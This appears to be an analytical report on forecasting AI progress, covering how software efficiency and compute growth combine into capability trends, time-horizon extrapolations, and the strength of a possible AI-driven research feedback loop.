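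METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's results and got

**time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

The formula gives GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, a time horizon of about three hours. Combining the formula with the 0.168 makes the horizon proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.62. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got a lower exponent, 0.454, by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025).

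| Software progress | Growth in effective compute | Horizon doubles every (exponent 0.454) | Horizon doubles every (exponent 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 15× | 6.8 months | 5.0 months |
| 10× a year | 50× | 4.7 months | 3.4 months |

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a measured doubling time of 7 months from 2019 and 4 months from 2024, so the table covers roughly the right range. Extrapolating the 4-month trend gives models that can do a month of software work by the end of 2027, while Whitfill and colleagues extrapolate the 7-month trend and get 2029.

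### How scale dependence blurs the split

The 59% share for compute assumes that software would still progress at 3× a year if training runs stopped growing. But part of the measured progress may come from scale-dependent gains, such as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute. That advantage grows by 5^0.28, or about 1.6×, a year if compute grows 5× a year and the exponent is 0.28, as in Gundlach and colleagues' fits.

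If a measured rate of 3× a year includes this whole effect, new methods and data contribute only 1.9×, and compute accounts for 76% of the growth in effective compute instead of 59%. If the measured rate is 10×, compute's share rises from 41% to 53%. Total growth is still 15× a year in the first case and 50× in the second, so the correction doesn't change a forecast in which compute keeps growing at the same pace.

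This example probably overstates the problem for recent estimates. Studies of models from 2023 to 2025 compare transformers with other transformers, so a growing advantage over LSTMs can't inflate their estimates. Other gains that depend on scale still could, but nobody has measured how large they are at the frontier.

The historical split also depends on the method. Epoch AI analyzed models from 2012 to 2023 using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. It attributed 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and more text, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The algorithms' share fell after about 2018, when growth in compute accelerated.

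### One technique in months

A technique with an efficiency multiplier m is worth the time that ordinary software progress would take to produce the same gain:

**months of software progress = 12 × ln m / ln(yearly software progress)**

Its effect on a forecast date is smaller, because growing compute would also have helped to close the gap:

**months by which the date moves = 12 × ln m / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)**

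For Google's SALT, with a multiplier of 1.38 on benchmark scores and about 1.04 on loss, the results are:

| | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.38 in software progress | 3.5 months | 1.7 months |
| Date moved by 1.38 | 1.4 months | 1.0 month |
| Date moved by 1.04 | 5 days | 4 days |
| Gains of 1.38 needed per year to produce the software rate | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Gains of 1.04 needed per year | 28 | 59 |

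These numbers depend on the assumptions that the leading developer adopts SALT, that the multiplier holds at frontier scale and that the gains are independent. Later milestones all arrive about a month earlier, but the time between them does not change.

Some inventions have been worth much more. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of algorithmic progress and Chinchilla scaling to 8 to 16 months. The Chinchilla estimate matches *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which calculates that the new balance of text and parameters cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4. With compute requirements halving every eight months, a factor of 2 is equivalent to 8 months of progress and a factor of 4 to 16. At the same pace, SALT's factor of 1.38 is equivalent to about 3.7 months.

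We can also express the gain in ECI points. If 14 points a year correspond to 15× growth in effective compute, a multiplier of 1.38 adds 1.7 points; if they correspond to 50× growth, it adds 1.2. The September 2026 entry on GPT-6 Astra in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists that model at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The small teacher's contribution would be less than the 2-point gap between these two leading models.

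### How a forecast can count the same gain twice

The ECI and METR's time horizon both measure finished models, which already include any savings their developers found. If software has progressed at 3× a year, the past trend includes the equivalent of 3.4 SALT-sized gains a year. A forecaster who extends the ECI by 14 points a year and then adds 1.7 points for SALT has probably counted SALT's gain twice, because the 14 points already include gains from developers continuing to find such savings.

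The extra points are justified only if SALT comes on top of the usual supply. Suppose developers find 4.4 such gains in a year instead of 3.4. Effective compute then grows by 15 × 1.38, or 20.7×, and the index rises by

**14 × ln 20.7 / ln 15 = 15.7 points**

A new paper should therefore change the forecast only to the extent that it shows gains arriving faster than before. One paper is weak evidence of that, because researchers also published many promising savings during the years the trend covers.

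The capability trend itself is a better place to look for faster progress. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a sudden doubling of capability growth in artificial data. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. It also produced false alarms in 38% of the artificial histories that had no acceleration.

On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. Frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. If compute grew 5× a year throughout, and capability kept responding to compute in the same way, software progress would have had to rise from about 1.6× to 12× a year. One extra gain of 1.38× would add only 0.05 units to that year's growth, far too little for the method to detect.

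### What remains if compute growth slows

Forecasters can often simply extend a capability trend if compute keeps growing at its usual pace, but if that pace changes, they have to know how much of the trend came from software.

Compute growth may slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading laboratories can outpace this for a while by buying a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that the laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

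If growth in training compute falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, the effect on the forecast depends on whether software progress slows too. Whitfill and colleagues assume it does, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model, new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so steady software progress requires ever more compute for experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves. When the model includes researchers as a second input, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

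The table shows how long a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute would take under each assumption. "Slows" means that the logarithm of the software rate falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute growth.

| Growth in training compute | Software progress | Software now at 3× a year | Software now at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Continues | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.5× a year | Continues | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
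| 2.5× a year | Slows | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| None | Continues | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| None | Slows to a stop | Never | Never |

We can't yet tell from historical data which of these assumptions is right. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which we'd expect whether software progress depended on compute or had its own steady pace. The proportional slowdown comes from the model of research that Whitfill and colleagues chose. Their comparison of Llama and Qwen models tests how capability responds to training compute, not how research responds to experimental compute. Their model of research also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute.

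Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI models reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

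Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated to the same 80% milestone and put it four years away if the horizon doubled every 170 days. According to the post, compute scaling would probably start to slow near the end of that period, when a forecast based on the trend alone is least reliable.

### GPT-5 and the choice of compute series

GPT-5 shows that capability can rise without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, however, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. At equal training compute, the difference would require an efficiency multiplier of about 28:

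**e^((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) = 28**

Epoch AI attributes the improvement mainly to post-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The post-training methods behind reasoning models then reduced the compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could replace a $200 million pre-training run with a $20 million one by spending $2 million on these methods.

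That tenfold saving would leave a factor of about 3 from other improvements. The estimate is rough, because using the value of k from Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 changes the 28 to 16 or 106. The comparison also exaggerates how far the frontier moved, because GPT-4.5 was not the most capable model of its time. The reasoning model o1 scored higher, at 2.28.

OpenAI saved compute in the final run, but its spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A forecaster who tracks only final training runs would see compute fall while OpenAI's total use of it grew.

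Post-training compute could also grow quickly because it started from a small base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase it tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further increase would then require a larger total training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected this pace to last little more than a year, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise predicted a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pre-training.

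The growth rate of training compute also depends on whether it is measured from the largest training runs or the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, a growth rate of at most 1.6× a year. The largest runs grew by 5× a year over the same period, but some of the models they produced, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their rivals.

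Capability growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 26× a year. If training compute grew 5× a year, the rate for the largest runs, software progress accounts for 5.3×. If it grew only 1.6×, the rate for the best models, software progress accounts for about 17×. Both pairs fit the same capability trend, but combining the 5× with the 17× would give 85× instead of 26×. A forecaster should take the software rate and the compute growth from the same set of models.

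### Cotra's forecast and its slow software rate

An error in the estimated rate of software progress can move a long-range forecast by decades. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the Biological Anchors forecast. She estimated how much training compute human-level AI might need, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain, and projected when a developer could afford that much, given falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. The forecast centred on the early 2050s.

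The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. It draws on John Crox's review of a related 2023 model by Tom Davidson.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

In logarithms, the slow rate assumed for algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute. Cotra based that rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a goal that no one has reached. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on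 any other.

A commenter on Cotra's later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* mentioned newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year. Even that corrected rate is too slow according to the figures in the table.

A rough calculation with the newer growth rate moves the median date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2032. On a log scale, growth of 10.7× a year is 1.85 times as fast as growth of 3.6× a year, so the distance that took 23 years from 2020 takes 12.4 years. When Crox ran the full model with the newer figures, he got 2030. This brings the forecast closer to current opinion, but nobody knows the true date, so that agreement doesn't show the forecast is correct.

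Astral Codex Ten also quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He objected that the model used single values for important quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He argued that a wide range for that rate would have made early dates look more likely and shown that Cotra should have spent more time on it.

### From an interval to a range of dates

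The best guess in the Epoch AI essay on software progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. To turn this into dates, choose a required rise in effective compute and repeat the calculation at each end of the interval. Here are the results for a 1,000-fold rise, starting at the end of 2026 with training compute growing at 5× a year:

| Software progress | Growth in effective compute | Time needed | Date |
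|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 10× | 3.0 years | End of 2029 |
| 10× a year | 50× | 1.8 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 50× a year | 250× | 1.3 years | Spring 2028 |

Slow software progress delays the central date by 15 months, while fast progress brings it forward by only about six. Uncertainty about compute growth matters much less here, since growth of 4× or 6× instead of 5× moves the central date by about a month.

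This method works if the target is an amount of effective compute. If the target is a level of capability, the range is misleading, because the estimated rate of software progress depends on how much capability compute is assumed to add. Assuming that compute adds little produces a fast estimate of software progress, but it also means that reaching the target takes far more effective compute.

A target 1.1 units above today's frontier, slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, takes two years to reach at 0.55 units a year. The next table varies k, the capability gained from compute, and sets the software rate so that each row reproduces the measured trend. In the last two columns, training compute slows but software progress continues.

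| k | Software progress | Effective compute needed | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 20× | 9,600× | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.168 | 5.3× | 700× | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.22 | 2.4× | 150× | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |

While compute keeps growing at 5× a year, the software rate has no effect on the date. The main uncertainty then comes from the capability trend, whose interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years. If compute growth falls to 2.5×, the software rate does affect the date, but by less than half a year. Whether software progress slows along with compute growth matters more, because if it does, reaching the target takes 3.5 years in every row.

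A forecaster who runs a simulation should draw the capability trend and k first, then calculate the software rate from them. Drawing k and the software rate independently would produce many combinations that contradict the measured trend. For example, software progress of 20× a year with a k of 0.22 implies almost twice the growth in capability that Ho and colleagues observed.

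## Judging whether the gains will continue or speed up

In the forecasts so far, software progress either holds steady or slows along with compute, but it could also speed up. AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so better models could speed up the research that produces the next ones. How much this speeds up progress depends on how efficiently research effort turns into savings, and on how much of the work needs computing power that clever researchers can't replace.

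### What research uses up

Researchers think of changes to the training method, and experiments show which changes work. The number of researchers and the number of experiments both need to grow for progress to stay fast. Compute for large training runs also matters, because some changes save little compute until the run is large.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of these inputs. Staff at the leading laboratories grew 2–3× a year from 2023 to 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

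Laboratories now also use compute to run AI models that help with research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, for example, or from 0.5% to 50%, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures that would show the actual levels.

### Returns to research

The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling all the effort ever spent makes training four times as efficient, that is two doublings, so the returns are 2. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the returns follow from their yearly growth:

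**returns to research = ln(yearly software progress) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)**

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to software research at OpenAI after 2022 by dividing the rate of software progress by the growth rate of research effort. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. Ho and Whitfill weighted compute at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, and staff at one-third. In logarithms, effort therefore grew by 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85, or 1.15, a year. Software progress of 3× a year has a logarithm of 1.10, so the returns are 1.10/1.15, or 0.96.

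To see why the number 1 matters, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research it can do. The first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

If returns are 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort, so each doubling needs four times as much work as the one before. The AI researchers work only twice as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If returns are 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, and the researchers, working twice as fast, finish it in 71% of the time.

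If the value is below 1, progress continues but the response to automation fades. If it is above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill point out that the formula puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The loop also assumes that training with less compute leads to more or better AI researchers. Running more copies of a model requires savings in inference, the compute needed to use it, which are a separate kind of progress.

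### Reasons to expect a speed-up

The estimate of 0.96 is based on software progress of 3× a year. At 10× a year, the best guess in Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay, the same calculation gives 2.30/1.15, or 2.0. Ho sees this as a reason to think an acceleration is more likely than earlier analyses suggested, but he isn't sure progress was that fast before the recent growth in post-training. If it wasn't, combining the 10× rate with effort growth from earlier years overstates the returns.

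The effort figures may also be too high. OpenAI's researchers borrow ideas from universities and other companies, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that outside work would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise the estimated returns. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of the returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1, with very wide ranges.

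Automated researchers might also find kinds of improvement that people have missed. Ho thinks such discoveries are probably hard, since people would otherwise have made them, but he can't rule out that a large population of very capable AIs would make them. Data is a promising area. Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train by trial and error, and that AI systems could help design them. Such progress might depend less on ever larger training runs.

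### Experiments need compute

Those estimates of the returns come from a period when researchers and compute grew together. If AI suddenly multiplies the researchers while the chips stay the same, each researcher has less compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill account for this with a common economic formula in which research effort is proportional to labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3). Doubling labour alone raises effort by only 26%, and the returns relevant to the loop fall to a third of their estimated value.

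| Software progress | Returns, all inputs growing | Returns, experimental compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3× a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50× a year | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The rows cover Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year. With compute fixed, the loop could accelerate by itself only if software progress exceeded about 30× a year, so raising the estimate from 3× to 10× isn't enough.

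The formula is a guess about a situation nobody has observed, and other formulas treat compute as a harder limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers one in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Even that would bring 30 years of progress in one year for as long as the pace lasted. The ratio of researchers to compute has also changed by orders of magnitude without stopping progress, which suggests a weaker limit than Davidson's formula implies. That argument is weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because the compute needed for each such experiment has grown along with those runs.

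Ho and Whitfill propose to measure how much compute limits research by randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they invent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method: laboratories could ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Which past advances needed large compute

A larger problem for the loop is that some measured software progress may have come from running old inventions at a larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs suggests. Estimates of the returns to research effort would then include gains that came from compute. If scale contributed 1.6× of a measured 3× a year, the returns fall from 0.96 to about 0.55, before any allowance for experiments.

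Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 1 to 100 lifts capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until compute grows. They also suggest that AI researchers with a fixed compute budget might get around this limit by looking for methods that suit small runs, since people may have invented methods for large runs because their runs kept getting larger.

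In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his team at the University of Chicago reviewed the development of the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek model families to find which past advances depended on large amounts of compute. They divided the advances into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help at large scale but do little for small models or even harm them.

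The team then tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, to measure how much extra compute the unimproved model would need to reach the same loss. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention), all classed as compute-independent, gave a combined multiplier of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, gave no gain in training at this size. For the transformer itself, Josephson cites gains of 10× to 50× at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain over the years.

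The experiment supports less than that figure suggests. It used only one model size, so it couldn't show how any gain changes with scale. The classification and the 10–50× came partly from earlier literature. FlashAttention mainly saves time by moving less data around the chip, so some of the 3.5× may not be a saving in FLOP. The team held the training data fixed and left out post-training. Nearly all the compute-dependent gain comes from the transformer and its derivatives, so it is hard to estimate how often such inventions occur.

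A gain that grows with scale may still be visible in small experiments. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already growing in very small models. Davidson similarly objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and adds that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100 chips. If so, a developer with a fixed but very large stock of chips could still discover a good deal, but would find it much harder to get the full gain from a method that needs a bigger final run.

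### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, builds the feedback loop into its forecasts. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasting model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching this milestone would take.

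In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The project's next update, on 16 August, added two more ways of forecasting the milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up work and one on revenue, and the dates moved slightly earlier again. On 10 November the project published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

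The median moved by about a year and a half in one quarter, which is a sign of how much these dates depend on recent evidence and judgement. The coding milestone also doesn't determine the rate of software progress, because a company could automate all its programming and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### A calculation of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues start from the loop itself and ask whether it is strong enough to speed up with no growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities:

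**loop strength = returns to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency)**

Above 1, each round of improvement produces a proportionally larger one. The researchers set the returns to 1 because they assume that software progress and research effort have both grown about 3× a year. From models with known compute, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

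They compare that threshold with experience at Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold increase in productivity, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Spread over those 16 points, the increase is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

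The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4× to 2×, and a gain of 2× would halve the loop strength to 0.28. Also, faster engineering speeds up only part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have corresponded to a gain of about 17%, which is above the threshold.

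Much of the result's apparent sensitivity to the rate of software progress disappears when the assumed values have to fit the capability trend. The index has risen 14 points a year while training compute grew 5× a year. If software progress had been 10× a year, effective compute would have grown 50× a year. At 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, the index would then have risen about 25 points a year instead of 14.

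| Inputs | Software progress | Points per unit of ln(efficiency) | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3× a year | 6.5 | 0.56 |
| Only software progress changed | 10× a year | 6.5 | 1.18 |
| Fitted to 14 points a year | 10× a year | 3.6 | 0.65 |
| Fitted to 14 points a year | 3× a year | 5.2 | 0.45 |

If a forecaster fits both numbers to the trend, the feedback loop stays below 1, too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. A forecaster who changes only the software rate would conclude that such an acceleration has begun.

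A loop strength below 1 can still speed up progress. In this model, if training compute stays fixed and the other research inputs keep growing, a loop strength of 0.56 eventually makes the logarithmic rate of software progress about 2.3 times what it would be without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3). This is a long-run result that assumes constant loop strength, so it is of little use for forecasting next year's progress.

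The calculation leaves out revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and could also speed up progress. In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

### Faster code and cheaper learning

Laboratories have published many signs that AI helps their research, but few of these signs measure software progress itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code isn't necessarily better, and writing it is only one part of research. In another Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released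 in 2025.

The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $150 a day in June to $600 by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. Willison guesses that it rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't show how much useful research this spending produced.

Anthropic also tests its models by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run faster. The speedup has risen from about 3× to about 52× across successive models. But a model trained with the faster code can perform the same arithmetic on the same text. If so, the code saves time but not FLOP, and its efficiency multiplier in this report's sense is 1. A forecaster who entered 52× as software progress would greatly overstate it.

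Gains from faster code also run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two necessary parts of a process each take half the compute, cutting one part's compute to zero only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then stalls on the rest.

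In METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 record, enough to pay people for a speedup of about 4%. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress flattened out after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. However, one small, heavily optimised program is a hard test, and newer models may make more progress.

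The most direct evidence on the overall pace is Anthropic's system card of September 2026, the safety and capability report for a new model. The company finds no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. If the company is right, software progress hasn't sped up from 3× a year to 9×, which would be a doubling on a logarithmic scale. A 50% speedup on that scale, to 5.2× a year, would still be compatible with the finding. Like the coding figures, this judgement is the company's own, and outsiders can't check it without data on training compute and research spending.

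### What to assume under each view

A forecaster who expects steady gains should project software progress at its measured rate and add nothing for AI's help, which the recent trend already includes. One who thinks software progress depends on compute growth should make the same forecast until compute growth slows, and then project slower software progress too.

Someone who expects a speed-up needs to choose when it starts, how large it is and how long it lasts. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold. Training compute grows 5× a year in every row except the second, and the speed-ups begin after one year.

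| View | Software now at 3× a year | Software now at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gains continue | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Compute growth falls to 2.5× a year and software slows with it | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| AI doubles the pace of software progress | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| AI triples the pace | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |

Doubling the pace of the gains brings the date forward by four to six months, much less than a compute slowdown can delay it. Doubling makes a larger difference for distant targets, and a self-sustaining loop would shorten the later stages far more than this table shows.

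That last possibility belongs in the forecast as a separate scenario with its own probability. In a METR survey of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Ho leans against an explosion because he expects strong compute bottlenecks, but if AI research is automated, he gives around a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. These estimates are personal judgements, and the survey predates the coding agents of 2026.
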